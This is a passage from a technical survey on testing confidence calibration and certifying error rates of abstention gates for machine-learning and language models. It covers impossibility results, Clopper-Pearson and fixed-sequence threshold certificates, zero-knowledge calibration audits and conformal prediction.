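Better statistical methods can't fully solve the problem. Lee and colleagues prove that if all we know about the calibration curve is that it is continuous, no test can reliably detect even an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1, however large the sample is.

For example, suppose a tester has 10,000 labelled answers with scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose also that this range is divided into ten billion equal slices, and a coin toss for each slice decides whether its answers are right 10 percentage points more often or 10 points less often than their scores imply. The ECE is then 0.1, and someone who relies on a score of 0.8 gets answers that are right either 70% or 90% of the time.

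The chance that any two of the 10,000 answers share a slice is only about 0.5%. When none do, the tester sees one answer per slice and doesn't know how its coin landed. Averaged over heads and tails, an answer scored $s$ is right with probability

$$\tfrac12(s+0.1)+\tfrac12(s-0.1)=s,$$

exactly as if the score were calibrated. A test that wrongly fails 5% of calibrated models will therefore catch, on average, at most about 5.5% of these miscalibrated ones. Collecting more data doesn't help in general, because the slices could always be thinner. Rounding off the edges of the slices makes the curve continuous without changing the argument.

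The proof by Lee and colleagues uses the same idea, which statisticians call Ingster's method. It mixes many possible miscalibrated models so that data from the mixture look almost like data from a perfectly calibrated model. In the worst case, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects miscalibration no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

Nobody expects a real model to have such a curve, and testing works if the curve is smooth enough. For a right-or-wrong outcome and a curve with limited slope, the smallest ECE that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$, so halving it takes between five and six times as much data. Lee and colleagues argue that smoothness is plausible for neural networks on clean image data, but they rely on an assumption about the shapes of the image classes that they call "essentially unverifiable". *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*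 (2025) assumes a limit on how much the curve moves up and down in total, and derives an upper bound on the calibration error that holds with high probability. In both cases, the certificate depends on a property of the curve that the labelled answers can't confirm.

The smoothness assumption matters only when a model passes the test. The test's false-alarm rate stays below its limit whether or not the curve is smooth, so a failure is good evidence of miscalibration. A pass is good evidence of calibration only if there is good reason to believe the curve is smooth. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may treat a model that passes as calibrated until there is evidence against it. That seems reasonable for comparing recalibration methods, but for a safety function the burden of proof should be on whoever claims the model is calibrated.

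Still, the ten-billion-slice curve would barely affect a threshold gate. The scores above a threshold of 0.8 span billions of slices of both kinds, and their calibration errors cancel. The error rate among accepted answers would be almost exactly what a calibrated score would give.

### Recalibration without a guarantee

Engineers often try to repair a miscalibrated score after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a constant chosen on held-out examples, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones. For a two-way outcome, both methods are one-to-one, meaning that answers with different scores before the repair still have different scores after it. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that no one-to-one method has a useful calibration guarantee that holds for every distribution of data.

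Their proof assumes a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share of right answers. The band from $\varepsilon$ below the score to $\varepsilon$ above it is then a confidence interval for that share. Now suppose that scores never repeat and a fair coin toss decides whether each answer is right, so the true share at every score is one half. The data would look the same if someone had fixed the result for every score beforehand, but then the true share at each score would be 0 or 1, and the band would have to reach it. The method can't distinguish the two cases, so its bands must be wide in both. Gupta and colleagues conclude that $2\varepsilon\ge 0.5-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, the guarantee can't be tighter than 20 percentage points either way, even with unlimited data.

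The methods can still work in practice. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling passed on all three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but failed on all six trained on two other image sets. An engineer who uses it therefore has to check the result each time, and the check has the limits already described.

A guarantee becomes possible if the engineer gives up the fine detail of the score. Suppose the engineer fixes $B$ bins in advance and replaces every score in a bin with the share of right answers among the $N_b$ labelled examples there. Gupta and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new score in every bin is within

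$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\delta)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\delta)}{N_b}$$

of the truth, where $\hat V_b$ is the variance of the right-or-wrong labels in the bin. With ten bins and $\delta=0.05$, a bin that is right 90% of the time gets a margin of about 5 percentage points from 1,000 examples. With 100 examples the margin is 30 points, which is close to worthless.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that when outcomes are noisy, any procedure that guarantees a low ECE for every distribution must usually produce a limited number of distinct scores.

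Language models that state their confidence in round numbers produce scores with few possible values. In Ortiz's video experiment, 137 answers had a stated confidence of about 0.9, and his counts imply that roughly 88% of them were right. That sample is too small for a tight margin of error, but anyone could collect more answers. The same model's token probabilities have many more possible values, so they can't be checked this simply. Stated confidence is therefore easier to verify, though not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

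### Calibration for each case

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A score could be calibrated overall while being too high for one group of patients and too low for another. In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) study a stricter requirement, that a forecast give the correct probabilities for each input. They consider forecasts of a numerical quantity, such as a neighbourhood's crime rate, and prove that no finite dataset can verify this property for a deterministic forecaster, one that always gives the same forecast for the same input.

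The proof again fixes the outcomes in advance, by drawing one outcome for every possible input from that input's true distribution. Because no input appears twice in a dataset, a dataset with fixed outcomes has the same distribution as an original one, when averaged over the ways of fixing them. So if a verifier approves the forecaster with probability $\kappa$ on the original data, it must also approve with probability at least $\kappa$ under at least one choice of fixed outcomes. But under that choice every outcome is certain, so a forecast that spreads its probability over several outcomes is wrong for every input.

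The frozen world is plausible for factual questions. If a model always gives the same date for a treaty, that date is either right or wrong, so the only correct confidence for that individual answer is 1 or 0. A confidence of 0.8 makes sense only for a group of similar questions, which somebody has to choose.

Testers can check calibration for groups they name beforehand. They can't check it for all sufficiently large groups at once, because Zhao and colleagues prove a similar negative result for that case. Checking average calibration isn't enough either. When Zhao and colleagues recalibrated their crime forecasts on average, calibration for the worst group did not improve. They avoid the impossibility by randomizing the forecast, which gives them a property they can verify. But a gate with a random score would sometimes release and sometimes withhold the same answer, and a forecast can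 be individually calibrated in this sense yet too vague to be useful. Conformal prediction has a related limit when its coverage must hold for each input.

### Weaker measures that a sample can settle

Nobody can estimate ECE without assumptions, so researchers have looked for weaker measures that they can estimate from a sample. One is the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. Hu and colleagues give a fast test for a closely related measure, which can detect errors down to the order of $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples. They also show that common binned versions of ECE need more data for the same precision.

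A gate can fail badly even when the distance from calibration is tiny. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a model is right on 75% of questions and gives every right answer a score of 0.749 and every wrong answer 0.751. Changing all the scores to 0.75 would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001. Yet a gate with a threshold of 0.75 releases all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. The ECE reveals the problem, since it is about 0.376. In more extreme cases, according to *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025), the distance can be almost zero while the ECE is almost one half.

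Random noise in the threshold would make the failure less severe, because the gate would release right and wrong answers at about the same rate. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes guarantees of this kind for people who randomise their decisions, but the guarantees are weak. With a calibration error of $\varepsilon$, they may limit the resulting loss only to the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

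Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure designed for thresholds, the cutoff calibration error. It takes every interval $I$ of scores and finds the worst total discrepancy:

$$\Delta=\sup_I\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[(R-S)\,\mathbf 1\{S\in I\}]\bigr|,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{S\in I\}$ is 1 if the score lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. For a gate, the relevant interval is everything above the threshold. Rearranging the definition for that interval gives

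$$\text{accepted error rate}\ \le\ 1-\text{mean score of released answers}+\frac{\Delta}{\text{answer rate}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.01 and the gate answers half the questions with a mean score of 0.95, at most 7% of the released answers are wrong. The measure gives sensible values for both awkward examples. It is nearly zero for the ten-billion-slice curve, which is harmless to a gate, and about 0.19 for the scores of 0.749 and 0.751.

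The cutoff error is testable without any smoothness assumption. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate from $n$ labelled answers is within

$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

of the true value. With 10,000 answers and $\delta=0.05$, that margin is 0.22, far too wide to be useful. Getting it down to 0.02 takes about 1.26 million labelled answers. The constant is probably pessimistic, but a certificate has to use a bound that somebody has proved.

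A small cutoff error also guarantees less than a small ECE. It ensures that no increasing transformation of the score would lead to much better decisions, but an arbitrary transformation, such as one that treats alternate slices differently, still might. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proves that no testable measure can rule out improvement by every transformation. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) presents another measure, rankECE, as both testable and useful for decisions, but that theorem implies that its guarantee must also be restricted in some way.

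### One threshold instead of the whole curve

An operator who only wants to know the accepted error rate can avoid most of these problems. Suppose the operator fixes the threshold at 0.8 before seeing any test labels, then draws cases independently from the population the gate will serve. Each released answer is either right or wrong, and each has the same chance $r$ of being wrong, where $r$ is the accepted error rate. If the gate releases $m$ answers, the number of wrong ones follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin:

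$$P(k\text{ wrong})=\binom{m}{k}r^k(1-r)^{m-k}.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the shape of the calibration curve. The curve can jump, oscillate or be wrong everywhere, because the test estimates only the error rate above the 0.8 threshold, which is a single number, and not the curve's infinitely many unknown values. If 40 of 1,000 released answers are wrong, the estimate is 4%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and the same distribution gives exact bounds for a certificate. Estimating the cutoff error takes much more data because it covers every interval at once.

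The miss rate can be tested in the same way if the system keeps the answers it withholds. Among the wrong answers in the sample, the number released by the gate also follows a binomial distribution.

The error-rate promise doesn't require a calibrated score, because an operator can measure the errors above the threshold whatever the score means. But the operator does have to fix the threshold in advance. If the operator tries a hundred thresholds on the same answers and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that threshold's low error count is partly luck, and the simple binomial calculation no longer applies. The measured error rate is also an average over all released answers, so it doesn't show that answers scored 0.97 are more likely to be correct than those scored 0.81.

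### An audit with a cryptographic proof

An outside auditor may be unable to run even a simple calibration check, because the provider won't share the model and the auditor won't trust the scores the provider reports. The provider may also have deliberately distorted the model's confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit for this situation based on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic protocols that let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

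The provider first commits to a model, which prevents it from substituting another during the audit. It then runs the model on a reference dataset and proves that each output came from the committed model. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence and adds up, still in encrypted form, the number of cases, the total confidence and the number of correct answers in each bin. Finally, the provider proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

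Checking each bin separately reveals miscalibration that the overall ECE understates. On a dataset for predicting income, the distortion raised the overall ECE only from 1.1% to 2.3%, but the confidence in the affected bin was off by 9 percentage points. Accuracy changed by about a tenth of a point, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the distortion. In the other four experiments, the gap in the affected bin was between 11 and 58 points.

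A failed audit shows that the model is miscalibrated on the reference data, but not why. As Rabanser and colleagues say, ordinary models also become miscalibrated by accident, so a failure is a reason to investigate rather than proof of bad intent. If the model passes, the cryptographic proof establishes only that the provider did the arithmetic correctly on these particular cases. It gives no margin of error for the wider population, and errors that cancel within a bin don't show up.

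The time and communication needed for each proof limit the size of the reference dataset. On a laptop, the proof took less than a second per case for small models on tabular data. For a ResNet-50 image classifier, which is tiny compared with a current language model, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case. At that rate, 10,000 cases would take 38 days.

The audit depends most on which cases the dataset contains. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected cases from the reference data, the distortion became much harder to detect. If the auditor supplies the data, the provider can't choose easy cases, but the auditor has to pay to collect and label cases the provider hasn't seen. Using the provider's data is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust that it is representative. Either way, a model can pass while being badly miscalibrated for a group of people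 that the dataset leaves out.

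## Setting the threshold with a certified error rate

An operator usually doesn't know in advance which threshold will keep errors under a limit. If they try many thresholds on labelled answers and keep the most permissive one whose observed error rate is under the limit, the true error rate will exceed the limit about half the time when the limit is tight enough to matter. This is because the observed rate at the chosen threshold tends to be only just under the limit, so the true rate is also close to the limit and could be on either side of it.

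Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured this on models that choose from options supplied by the caller, such as a list of possible user requests. They treated 2,000 questions as the whole population, so they knew the true error rate at every threshold, and drew 10,000 calibration sets from it. With a limit of 1%, the obvious method gave a threshold whose true error rate exceeded the limit in 39% to 53% of the draws. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, found failure rates of 49% to 73% on simulated data with a limit of 5%. The method has no guarantee, so these failures don't contradict any theorem. To get a guarantee, the operator has to compare the limit with a pessimistic estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate.

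### The procedure

1. Freeze the model and the score, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the weights of any probe.
2. Choose the error limit $\alpha$, the acceptable chance of a false certificate $\delta$, and $G$ candidate thresholds, all before seeing any calibration labels.
3. Draw a calibration set from the population the gate will serve, run the model on it and grade the answers.
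4. For each threshold, count the $m$ answers the gate would release and the $k$ of them that are wrong.
5. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate from $m$ and $k$.
6. Keep the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is at most $\alpha$. If none passes, withhold everything.

The upper limit in step 5 comes from Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. It is the error rate $b$ that solves

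$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\frac{\delta}{G}.$$

If the true error rate were above $b$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors would be below $\delta/G$. Dividing by $G$ corrects for trying several thresholds. Each upper limit has at most a $\delta/G$ chance of falling below the true rate, so the chance that any of the $G$ limits does so is at most $\delta$. The operator can therefore choose a threshold after seeing all the results.

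Suppose an operator labels 500 answers, sets $\alpha=\delta=0.10$ and tries five thresholds, so that each limit uses $0.10/5=0.02$:

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.60 | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 13.0% |

Simply checking whether the observed error rate is under 10% would lead the operator to choose a threshold of 0.60, where the rate is 9.5%. The certified method selects 0.80, which releases half as many answers. If the operator had tried thirteen thresholds instead of five, 0.80 would have failed certification too.

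### The 2017 version

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced this kind of certificate for neural networks. Its algorithm finds the threshold by binary search. It tests a threshold in the middle of the sorted calibration scores, moves to a more permissive one if the test passes or a stricter one if it fails, and repeats. With $n$ calibration examples it tests about $\log_2 n$ thresholds, so 5,000 examples require a correction for only 13 tests. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

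Their best-known result is for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five. They report a guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, of at most 2% errors while answering almost 60% of the test images. The stated confidence is probably too high. By a rough calculation from their table, the gate released about 14,800 calibration images, of which about 269 were wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, that few errors would occur about 5% of the time, but 99.9% confidence allows at most 0.1%. To certify the 2% bound at that confidence, they would have needed an observed error rate near 1.6% instead of 1.8%, and so probably a stricter threshold. The theorem is sound, and the error rate on separate test images was 1.9%, within the bound. Anyone can repeat this check on a vendor's certificate if the vendor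 reports $m$, $k$, $G$ and $\delta$.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, recast the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the true error rate exceeds $\alpha$. The p-value is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors among $m$ answers if the error rate were exactly $\alpha$:

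$$p=P\bigl(\text{Bin}(m,\alpha)\le k\bigr).$$

Rejecting the hypothesis when $p\le\delta/G$ gives the same decisions as the Clopper-Pearson limit. Using hypothesis tests also allows better ways of handling many thresholds. One of these, fixed-sequence testing, doesn't divide $\delta$ by $G$. The operator starts from the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full $\delta$, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed.

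The procedure is valid because it can't certify or move past the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is above $\alpha$ unless that threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee doesn't require errors to fall steadily as the threshold rises, so reversals like the one Doku found with film ratings can reduce the number of questions answered but can't invalidate the certificate. It does require the operator to fix the order of the thresholds without looking at the calibration data.

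In the example, the upper limit for the 0.70 threshold falls from 10.7% to about 9.3% when the test uses the full 0.10. In fixed-sequence testing, the first four thresholds pass and 0.60 fails, so the procedure selects 0.70. This releases 300 answers instead of 200 with the same labels.

If the first threshold is very strict, it may release so few calibration answers that it can't pass even with no errors, and the procedure would then stop there. Brom and Weigang skip such thresholds, and Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that released fewer than 25 examples in their ImageNet test. An unlucky error among the most confident answers can still end the search early. For one model in Brom and Weigang's comparison, with a 5% limit, fixed-sequence testing released an average of 471 answers per thousand, while Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search released 694.

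Continuing past a failure, in case a lower threshold passes, can release more answers, but it has no guarantee. Brom and Weigang tried it with a slightly different bound. It released more answers on average than fixed-sequence testing in 128 of 190 evaluations and fewer in none. In their main comparison, it broke the limit in at most 3.7% of draws, within the usual tolerance of 5%. With the Clopper-Pearson limit, the most they can prove is that the chance of a false certificate is at most $\delta$ plus the chance that the two searches would choose different thresholds, and nobody can observe that second chance directly.

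### A version for language models

The same procedure works for language models, given a score and a way to grade answers. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, used semantic entropy from ten sampled answers as the score. They tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where an answer counted as right if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. With a 5% limit, the largest model averaged a 4% error rate on the 62% of test questions it answered, compared with 8.8% on all test questions.

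Dong and Shinnou's theorem uses a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides $\delta$ by the length of the list. Their printed algorithm instead tries every observed score as a threshold, tests each at the full $\delta$, and keeps going after a failure. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that procedure has to stop at the first failure, so the theorem doesn't cover the printed algorithm. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also skips the correction for testing multiple thresholds, but explicitly claims no guarantee for the whole search.

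Most of the error rates that Dong and Shinnou measured were still under the limit, but there were exceptions. With Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA and a 5% limit, a threshold passed in only one of 100 random splits of the data, and 5.7% of the released test answers in that split were wrong. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a threshold passed in 14 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. These are few splits, but they suggest that a certificate is less trustworthy when the procedure rarely issues one.

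### A poor score costs answers

As with a single fixed threshold, these guarantees hold however bad the score is. If the score were random, every threshold's true error rate would equal the base error rate. With a base error rate of 20% and a limit of 10%, every threshold would exceed the limit, and the procedure would withhold everything in at least $1-\delta$ of draws.

Zhou and Wang show that a certified gate can release very little when its score is weak. One of their scores, for detecting AI-generated images, had an AUROC of 0.835. With a 20% limit, the certified gate released 10% of images on average, and with a 40% limit it released 72%. Their scores for detecting faulty machines by sound had AUROCs of 0.65 or less, and with a 20% limit the certified gate released almost nothing. The obvious method released some recordings, but it broke its limit in 20% to 68% of the splits.

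A certificate is therefore not evidence that the model is more confident when it is more likely to be right. If the base error rate on a workload is already below the limit, even a random confidence score can be certified, given enough labelled answers. To judge the score, a buyer also needs the answer rate and the base error rate.

The same method can also limit the miss rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several error rates at once by accepting a threshold only if it passes every test. Limiting the miss rate requires collecting wrong answers, which an accurate model produces slowly.

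### How many labelled answers a certificate needs

The least demanding case is a threshold with no errors among its $m$ released calibration answers. Only the first term of the Clopper-Pearson sum is left, so the upper limit solves

$$(1-b)^m=\frac{\delta}{G}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=1-\left(\frac{\delta}{G}\right)^{1/m}.$$

Requiring $b\le\alpha$ and taking logarithms gives the smallest possible sample:

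$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(G/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\delta=0.10$, the minimum numbers of released answers, all of them right, are:

| Error limit | One threshold | Twenty thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 51 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 5,296 |

Lowering the error limit by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many answers, while trying more thresholds adds comparatively few. These minimums assume that none of the released answers is wrong, but real gates release some errors. Balaji (2026) calculates in *Certified by Abstention* that with twenty thresholds and a 10% limit, a gate whose observed error rate is half the limit needs about 195 released answers, compared with 51 for a gate with no observed errors.

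The minimums also count only released answers, but the operator has to label the withheld ones as well to compare thresholds. If the right threshold releases 30% of cases, the operator has to label about 170 answers to get 51 released ones. This is expensive when an expert has to grade each answer.

Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that many papers use, is also valid but looser than Clopper-Pearson. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 candidate thresholds and $\alpha=\delta=0.10$, certifying a threshold takes 380 released answers without an error under Hoeffding, compared with 73 under Clopper-Pearson. With 200 calibration examples, Hoeffding's inequality therefore couldn't certify even a perfect detector at these settings.

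### Rare certificates

Balaji studied what happens when labels are scarce. He tested seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Their accuracy ranged from 33% to 91%. For each model he had 67 to 158 calibration problems, about as many as someone might grade by hand, and he used only one solution per problem in each run because solutions to the same problem aren't independent. He tested three main scores, one based on token probabilities, one on features decoded from the hidden states, and one on a probe, for a total of 21 model-score pairs.

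His standard procedure tests up to twenty sizes for the released set, such as the 10 or 20 most confident answers. The thresholds then depend on the calibration scores, but he proves that the certificate is still valid if the operator excludes the answer exactly at the threshold from both the count and the released set.

A useful limit must be below the base error rate, so Balaji set it at three-quarters of that rate, with $\delta=0.10$. For 15 of the 21 pairs, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of 1,000 random runs. The average answer rate was 5%, including runs in which the gate withheld every answer. The minimum sample size explains most of these low rates. For Qwen3-8B, which was wrong on about 9% of problems, even a limit equal to the base error rate required 58 released answers without an error. There were only 74 calibration problems, and the model got about seven wrong,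 so a mediocre score had to rank all seven outside the top 58.

The three scores performed very differently, and the probe was the best on average. With Qwen3.5-4B, it got a certificate in 62% of runs and released an average of 39% of answers. Across the models, the answer rate at a limit equal to the base error rate depended more on how well the score ranked answers than on how accurate the model was.

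Rare certificates create a problem of interpretation. The guarantee is that the procedure issues a false certificate in at most a share $\delta$ of all draws of the calibration set. A draw in which it issues nothing counts as a success, since a gate that releases nothing makes no errors. But an operator only acts on certificates that exist. Balaji's theorem gives the relevant probability:

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{issued})=\frac{P(\text{issued and false})}{P(\text{issued})}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{P(\text{issued})}.$$

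If $\delta$ is 0.10 and the procedure issues a certificate in 20% of draws, up to half of its certificates could be false. If it issues one in 10% of draws or fewer, the guarantee allows all of them to be false. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, certify with probability 0.10 that the gate can release everything, and otherwise certify nothing. If the base error rate is above the limit, all its certificates are false, yet it meets the formal definition of validity.

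Real test sets are too small to show whether an issued certificate is false, so Balaji simulated scores for which he could calculate the true error rate. He drew 20,000 calibration sets in each of eight settings. Five of them show the pattern:

| Base error rate | AUROC | Calibration examples | Error limit | Draws with a certificate | False, of all draws | False, of issued certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
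| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.75% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 69% |

False certificates occurred in at most 0.3% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%. But the share of issued certificates that were false ranged from almost none to more than two-thirds. Reporting only the failure rate over all draws would make all five settings look equally safe.

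When a certificate was false, the true error rate was usually only slightly above the limit. In the seven settings with enough failures to measure, the excess was typically 4% to 12% of the limit, so a certified 10% would really be 10.4% to 11.2%. For one in ten false certificates, the excess was at least 13% to 28%, depending on the setting. In the eighth setting, the procedure issued only two certificates in 20,000 draws. Both were false, with true error rates 1.54 and 1.63 times the limit. An error rate of 11% instead of 10% would hardly matter for many uses, but it would matter to a regulator who treats the certificate as a pass mark.

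Balaji also proposes a better procedure for small samples, a variant of fixed-sequence testing. It fixes the thresholds using training data, so that they don't depend on the calibration set. It then starts at a threshold that should release somewhat more answers than the minimum, because at the minimum a single error would make the test fail. The starting point is chosen by simulation before anyone looks at the calibration data.

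With the limit at three-quarters of the base error rate, this procedure raised the average answer rate from 5% to 16% and the share of runs with a certificate from 10% to 28%. It released more answers than the standard procedure for all 21 pairs. In six simulated settings, it issued false certificates in at most 5.5% of draws, again under the permitted 10%. In the four settings where it issued certificates in at least 40% of draws, 6% to 11% of those certificates were false. The procedure doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of issued certificates that are false, but issuing certificates more often tightens the bound in the theorem.

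More labels help if the score is good. Balaji's simulation used a base error rate of 16% and a limit of 12%. When the score had an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 calibration problems were enough for a certificate in most draws, and about 500 were enough for the gate to release half of the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems weren't enough to release half. An operator can run such a simulation before paying for labels.

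The measured answer rates come from small models, one set of mathematics problems and one prompt format, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models would achieve. The theorem and the minimum sample apply to a model of any size, but a more accurate model needs a stricter error limit for the gate to be useful. If the base error rate is 0.2%, a useful limit might be 0.1%, and with twenty thresholds the certificate would then require at least 5,296 released answers without an error.

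### What the certificate covers

A valid certificate bounds the share of wrong answers among those the gate releases, in the population that supplied the calibration set. It applies only to one fixed combination of model, prompt, score and threshold. If the provider updates the model, the operator needs a new certificate, because the new model's scores may rank answers differently even if it is better on average. The certificate also depends on how a wrong answer is defined. In Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA results, an answer counts as wrong if its similarity to the reference falls below 0.6, so the certified share may differ from the share that a person would call false.

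The value of $\delta$ applies to one attempt. If an operator collects a fresh calibration set after each failure and stops when a certificate appears, every attempt adds to the chance of a false certificate. With $\delta=0.10$, the guarantee would allow a better than even chance of at least one false certificate in seven attempts. The actual chance would usually be much lower, as Balaji's simulations suggest, but an auditor should still ask how many attempts there were.

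The certified error rate is an average over different kinds of cases. In Zhou and Wang's test of AI-generated images, the threshold was certified for an error rate of 20% overall, but the rate among accepted images was at most 2% for images from two of the generators and 23% to 30% for images from two others. An operator can certify each group separately, but each group then needs its own minimum sample.

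The certificate adds no information about an individual answer beyond its score. Brom and Weigang looked at 728 answers to which Jev, a commercial model, had assigned a probability of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, and found that four were wrong. A gate that released all 728 would have had an error rate of about 0.5%, low enough for many purposes, but neither the score nor a certificate could have separated the four wrong answers from the other 724.

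## What conformal prediction guarantees about abstention

Clopper-Pearson certificates bound the share of wrong answers among those a gate releases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the late 1990s, instead turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, called the set coverage. Engineers can build an abstention gate from these sets, but a set coverage of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the released answers are right.

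### From scores to a set of candidates

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model, $n$ labelled calibration examples that played no part in its training, and a tolerated probability $\alpha$ that the set leaves out the true answer. For a multiple-choice model that gives answer $y$ the probability $p_y(x)$, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration example, compute the score $s_i = 1-p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high when the model gave the true answer a low probability.
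2. Sort the scores and find the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. Call it $\hat q$.
3. For a new input, put every answer whose own score is at most $\hat q$ into the set:

$$C(x)=\{y:\ 1-p_y(x)\le\hat q\}.$$

With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.10$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks. Suppose the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, and then it is no higher than $\hat q$, so the true answer is in the set. In general,

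$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the model or the form of the data distribution. A bad model still achieves the promised coverage, but with larger prediction sets. The guarantee does require exchangeability, which fails when deployment brings different kinds of cases from those in the calibration data.

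A language model can't list every possible answer to an open-ended question, so the prediction set has to come from a few sampled answers, which may not include the true one. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a candidate label that stands for everything the model did not produce. If the samples lack the true answer on 35% of questions and the user wants 90% coverage, the set has to include that label on at least 25% of questions, and a gate abstains on those.

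### Answering only when one candidate is left

The simplest conformal gate releases an answer when the set holds exactly one candidate and otherwise abstains. With the cut-off of 0.15 from above, the decision depends on whether the second most probable option enters the set, so the gate can release a less confident answer and withhold a more confident one. If a model gives its five options probabilities of 0.50, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11, the set has one candidate and the gate releases an answer with 50% confidence. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.16 and three smaller ones, the set has two candidates and the gate withholds an answer with 80% confidence.

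Suppose such a gate handles 1,000 cases with these results:

| | Set contains the truth | Set leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 420 | 80 | 500 |
| Several candidates | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The set coverage is 900/1,000, or 90%, exactly as promised. The accepted error rate is 80/500, or 16%. Sets with several candidates are easier to get right, so they raise the average coverage, but the gate never releases them. All that the coverage guarantee implies about released answers is

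$$\text{accepted error rate}\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{\text{answer rate}},$$

which is 20% here. For a gate that answers only 10% of cases, the bound is 100%.

With just two possible answers, the rate can be calculated exactly. A set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so every other error falls on a single-candidate set. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive

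$$\text{accepted error rate}=\frac{\alpha-P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one candidate})}.$$

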